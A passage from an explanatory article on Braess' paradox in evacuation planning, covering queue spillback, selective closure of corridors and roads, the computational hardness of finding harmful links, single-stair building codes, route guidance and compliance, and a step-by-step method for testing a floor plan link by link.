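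This case meets all four conditions for Braess' paradox, allowing for slightly uneven route choices when the cross-link is closed. The same travellers set out at the same times, and opening the cross-link does not narrow any route. Nobody can gain by switching routes alone. The queue physically blocks the fork, but it forms only because everyone has changed to the same route.

Spillback also weakens the objection that people can't learn from an evacuation because it happens only once. With the cross-link open, the mean trip would be about 33 minutes in both versions if everyone took the shortest route without prior experience. Learning cuts this to 17.6 minutes where queues stay on their link, but it doesn't help with spillback, because everyone taking the shortest route is already the equilibrium.

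These are test networks, however, and few buildings have links that take ten minutes to walk. The result shows what can go wrong when queues take up room, but a particular floor plan may not have the proportions for it to happen.

The mall model assumes that queues take up no room, which affects how far its results can be trusted. Wang and Lv argue that pedestrian traffic, unlike road traffic, is not sensitive to spillback, and in corridors 10 or 20 metres wide they may be right. The assumption is less safe on the staircases. With 50,000 people and nine starting points, an average of about 5,600 would gather at each. Even at the highest density that the grid model of Crociani and colleagues allows, they would fill about 890 square metres. Most of that queue would stand on the stairs and floors above, where it could stop people from reaching a less crowded staircase. Thunig and Nagel conclude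 that models without spillback tend to underestimate the paradox, and the mall model leaves out the floors where spillback could occur.

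## Closing routes, guiding people and designing for selfish choice

If a corridor slows an evacuation, a planner can close it, steer people away from it, or leave it out of the building's design. Closing it sounds simplest, and traffic engineers have studied road closures for evacuations by car.

### Closing the roads that the best plan leaves empty

*Blocking roads to increase the evacuation efficiency* (Huibregtse, Hegyi and Hoogendoorn, 2012) starts from a plan that assigns everyone a route. Drivers deviate from such a plan partly by using roads that it leaves empty, so Huibregtse and colleagues block those roads. In two cases, the closures made the evacuation 10.0 and 13.4 percent more efficient than no intervention. Efficiency here is calculated from arrivals, so the percentages don't translate directly into time saved.

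This rule works in the ten-traveller network, where the best plan leaves the cross-link empty and blocking that link brings back the 15-minute trip. The rule can fail when the best plan sends a few people along a harmful link. In the building with four ranges, the best plan for 50 people puts 14 of them on the cross-link, so the rule would leave that link open, although closing it would cut the mean time from 25.5 seconds to 22.5.

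A planner also has to decide without knowing the size of the crowd. Closing that cross-link permanently would save each person three seconds in a crowd of 50, but it would delay each person by almost five seconds in a crowd of 20 and almost four in a crowd of 400. A door that opens only from b to a would block the harmful shortcut, which runs from a to b, without delaying the crowd of 400, because large crowds use the link from b to a. The crowd of 20 would still lose its shortcut.

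Wang and Lv conclude that blocking links to approach the system optimum was "often counterproductive in practice". In their mall model, no closure helped people who knew the travel times. But they closed links one at a time or at random, whereas Huibregtse and colleagues pick the links that the best plan does not need. The mall results are therefore a good reason not to close corridors on a hunch, but weaker evidence against closures chosen for a particular crowd.

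### Planning for people who choose for themselves

A planner can also predict how people will respond to each possible closure, as Kimms and Seekircher (2016), in *Network design to anticipate selfish evacuation routing*, do for street networks. The problem has two levels. The planner moves first and picks a set of links to close, C. Evacuees then choose their routes in what remains, R(C). The planner's task is to

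minimise T(C, R(C)) over all possible sets C,

where T is the clearance time. The planner controls C but has to accept whatever routes people then choose.

An advantage of closing routes is that the planner only has to announce where the barriers are, rather than give everyone a route. *Evacuation Planning under Selfish Evacuation Routing* (Seekircher, 2017) cites a household survey about Hurricane Ivan in which fewer than 4 percent of people would follow official route instructions and more than 90 percent preferred a familiar or usual route. People in a burning building may respond differently to a warden standing in front of them.

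Seekircher's procedure reverses the usual order and works in rounds. Evacuees choose routes, the program computes closures that would improve the result, and evacuees choose again in the altered network. One example shows why a single round is not enough. Three people start next to one exit and three next to another, while a seventh, further away, heads for the first exit. The program closes the seventh person's route to that exit to redirect him or her to an unused third exit, but the person goes to the second exit because it is closer. It takes another closure to get one person to use the third exit.

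These closures do not necessarily cure Braess' paradox. Seekircher calls the free choices "user-optimal", but the simulated evacuees choose without taking anyone else into account. Some take the route that would be shortest or fastest in an empty network, others take a random one, and none of them switch. In another of Seekircher's examples, a driver waits in a queue and gets out after five periods. When a barrier forces the driver onto a longer, empty route, the trip takes four. The driver could have taken that route without the barrier, so the network was not at a user equilibrium. The powerhouse simulation was not at one either.

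Seekircher tested two methods on nine street networks from real cities, with 68 to 158 street sections and 500 to 900 evacuees. The first method divides the network into parts with one exit each and closes every connection between the parts. This cleared the networks considerably faster than free choice, especially with larger crowds. The second method closes individual connections and did even better on average.

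In a further test of the second method at four levels of demand, the closures usually lengthened the evacuation at the highest level. Seekircher relates this to Pas and Principio's finding that the paradox disappears at high demand. But the best set of closures can't be worse than none, because the planner can choose to close nothing. The longer times must therefore come from the search, which never reopens a connection it closed in an earlier round. A later version, which also tries leaving out some of the closures, found a faster evacuation in 132 of 360 test cases, usually by only one or two nine-second periods.

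### Why the search for harmful links is hard

In 2006 Tim Roughgarden proved that no fast method can come close to the best set of closures in every network, where the best set gives the shortest travel time at a user equilibrium. With linear link times, no fast method can guarantee a travel time below 4/3 of the best. With link times of any shape, the factor is n/2, rounded down, for a network with n junctions. Both limits hold if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists accept and that rules out fast methods for a large class of hard problems.

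Leaving every corridor open already achieves both guarantees. With linear link times, the evacuation then takes at most a third longer than it would with the best closures. This is a fairly reassuring default, although the theorem applies to static equilibria for people with one starting point and one destination.

The result describes how the work grows in the worst case, so it matters less than it sounds for a building with a few dozen links. Twenty links have about a million possible sets of closures. If each set takes a thousandth of a second to evaluate, a computer can try them all in 17 minutes. Thirty links would take 12 days, and forty would take about 35 years.

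An engineer can also limit the search to closing a few links at a time. With thirty links, there are 4,525 ways to close one, two or three of them. A network model could check these in seconds, and a detailed simulation that takes a minute for each could check them in about three days. Many links can't be closed because they are somebody's only way out. Seekircher's program identifies some of these beforehand, which saved about 10 percent of the computing time on average. Even so, the largest street network, with 158 sections, took more than 48 hours at the highest demand.

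### What a second way out is for

If a network is divided into parts with one exit each, a fire that reaches an exit traps everyone in that part until somebody removes a barrier.

Seekircher tested the loss of exits by removing a quarter of them at random, and then half, in networks with 800 evacuees.

| Exits remaining | Mean increase in clearance time, free choice | Mean increase with one-exit parts |
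|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 36 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes the planner redraws the parts around the remaining exits before anyone leaves. Under free choice, losing exits lengthened the evacuation in 51 of the 53 combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. Removing an exit appears much riskier than removing a connection between two routes.

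Building codes guard against the loss of an exit. Gachuche, Ali and Beshir (2026), in *Fire Safety in single-exit stair residential buildings*, a review for Canada's National Research Council, write that many modern codes require at least two exit stairs from most floor areas. Residential buildings below a certain height can be exempt. The limit for a single stair is 6 metres in Canada's national code, 9 in the International Building Code in the United States, 18 in the United Kingdom, 50 in France and 54 in China. In most codes, the exemption also depends on the number of occupants, the distance to the stair and whether there are sprinklers.

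Research has not settled which limit is right. Gachuche and colleagues reviewed 194 studies, only 9 percent of which dealt explicitly with a single exit stair, and concluded that nobody can yet say how the safety of one stair compares with that of two. The case for a second stair therefore depends less on measured evacuation times than on the possibility that smoke or fire makes the first one unusable. An equilibrium model leaves out this possibility because every link in it stays open.

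The requirement for two stairs seldom conflicts with the advice from Braess' paradox. Two separate stairs from the same hall are parallel routes, which cannot produce the paradox as long as queues don't block the way to either. A passage that joins the stairs halfway down does create a conflict, because it can attract too many people but also lets them change stairs when smoke fills one.

With the cross-link closed, five of the ten travellers reach A after five minutes. If fire has cut off the wide link from A to D, they walk back to O in another five minutes, then take the wide link to B in ten and the narrow link to D in five. They get out after 25 minutes. With the cross-link open, all ten take the shortcut and get out after 20 minutes, whether or not the wide link from A to D is usable.

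If the building stays safe for 22 minutes, closing the cross-link saves no additional people in an ordinary evacuation and strands five when the wide link fails. If the building stays safe for only 17 minutes, closing the cross-link saves all ten people when nothing fails, and leaving it open saves nobody. Closing a route can therefore be right when time is very short, but a planner has to weigh the lives saved against the chance that another route fails.

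### Guidance that keeps every route open

Signs and wardens can in principle achieve the best split of people between routes, the system optimum, without closing a spare route. At this optimum, each route in use has the same total when its travel time is added to the delay that one more person on it would cause others. Travel times alone can differ, so people on a slow route can often see a faster one, and the plan works only if they don't take it.

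A version of Pigou's two-road example shows how much time some people may have to sacrifice for the group. A hall has a wide passage that always takes 72 seconds and a narrow one that takes 60 seconds if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer do. Without guidance, everyone takes the narrow passage and gets out in 60 seconds. The plan that minimizes total person-time sends 40 percent of the people through the wide passage. The other 60 percent then need only 36 seconds, and the mean falls to 50.4 seconds.

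People sent the long way take 12 seconds longer than they would under free choice, and twice as long as everyone else. The clearance time also rises from 60 seconds to 72. A planner who wants the last person out as soon as possible would let everyone use the narrow passage, so whether the signs should send anyone the long way depends on which measure the planner chooses.

Guidance doesn't need full compliance to be useful. Suppose signs direct the ten travellers to the old routes, but a share q of them ignore the signs and take the open cross-link, half of them from each old route. The times in minutes are then

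- 15 + 5q for those who follow the signs,
- 10 + 10q for those who ignore them,
- 15 + 5q² on average.

If half the people obey, the mean falls from 20 minutes to 16.25, which removes three quarters of the added delay. Serrano, Lujak and Vizzari (2026), in *When shortest is not safest*, also cite simulations in which even limited compliance could sometimes ease congestion significantly. But the people who obey need 17.5 minutes, while the others need 15. If q is the share of people who ignore the signs, the gap is 5 − 5q minutes, so the temptation to ignore them is greatest when almost everyone else obeys.

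For this reason a warden may work better than a sign. A warden can close the cross-link by standing in front of it, and reopen it as soon as smoke appears elsewhere. The large gains from guidance in the powerhouse simulation depended on everyone obeying. Telling people about more routes without directing them can backfire, as it did for the visitors who learned of the staff passage.

### Signs that respond to the fire

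Newer guidance systems change the recommended route as the danger moves. *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step* (2026) describes Safe Step, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for electronic exit signs. It learned by trial and error from a building's layout and simulated fires. In a real fire, it would use live sensor readings to choose the route with the lowest total dose of toxic gas. If a fire near the closest exit is likely to make it deadly by the time someone arrives, the signs would point to a more distant one.

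The dose is a more useful measure than walking time when smoke is the main threat, because it depends on where people walk as well as how long they take. So far, Safe Step covers only single-storey plans and doesn't represent evacuees getting in each other's way. The safest exit for one person might be a poor choice for 200 people who all see the same sign. Drivers with live forecasts had this problem when they all responded to the same information. NIST plans to add interactions between evacuees, and its researchers expect such technology to start appearing in five to ten years.

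Serrano and colleagues studied how route guidance combines with information about hazards. In half of their simulations, people knew only about nearby hazards. In the other half, cameras, smoke detectors and message panels kept them informed about hazards throughout the building. Within each half, the guidance favoured either the quickest routes or "agile" ones, which pass through central places where people can still change direction. Better information consistently shortened the evacuation and made it safer. Agile routes helped most when a hazard appeared late or the layout was complex, especially if people were well informed.

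An agile route needs the kind of connection that can cause Braess' paradox, such as a passage between two stairs. Serrano and colleagues list the possible routes using nominal walking times, which do not depend on how many people the guidance sends the same way. They also assume that everyone follows the guidance, which they call a simplifying limitation. Their results support keeping flexible routes open, but a designer would still have to check whether the central junctions can handle the crowd.

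### Checking a plan link by link

Wang and Lv's link-by-link test of the mall is a useful template for checking other plans. A fuller check would also test smaller crowds and additional assumptions about what people know, and would measure clearance time as well as total person-time.

1. List the links to test. These are mainly corridors that two routes use in opposite directions, doors between wings, and narrow doors whose queue could block a fork.
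2. Draw, say, 20 random sets of starting positions, and run each set with the link open and with it closed.
3. Test about ten crowd sizes, from nearly empty to full. The harmful range may lie well below full occupancy.
4. Vary what people know. They might follow the shortest route on the floor plan, respond to the queues they can see, misjudge travel times, or settle into an equilibrium over repeated runs.
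5. Report total person-time and clearance time from a common start. If they disagree, the choice depends on how the danger grows.
6. If a closure looks useful, repeat the test with each of the other routes blocked in turn.

With 12 links, ten crowd sizes and four assumptions about knowledge, the first five steps involve 520 cases and 10,400 runs, which would take one processor about a week at a minute per run. The equilibrium runs take longer, so it makes sense to search with a fast network model first and simulate only the suspicious links in detail. The 12 links also form 66 pairs, and a few are worth testing where two passages offer the same shortcut.

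An engineer can test guidance by varying how many people obey it. In *Optimizing Evacuation Instructions while anticipating Traveler Compliance Behavior*, Pel and Huibregtse describe a study in which the share of travellers taking the prescribed routes was fixed at values from 0% to 100%. The rest headed for the nearest destinations along user-equilibrium routes.

The pattern of results indicates which remedy to try first.

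| Closing the link helps | Likely cause | First remedy to test |
|---|---|---|
| only when people misjudge travel times | the link is a bad option | a clear sign at the junction |
| only when people ignore queues | they overlook quicker ways out | guidance to those exits |
| at a user equilibrium | Braess' paradox | wider bottlenecks, or a warden at the link |
| even if nobody changes route | physical obstruction | a different junction or door |

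If these remedies fail, closing the link may still be worthwhile, provided everyone can get out in time even if a fire blocks any one of the remaining routes.
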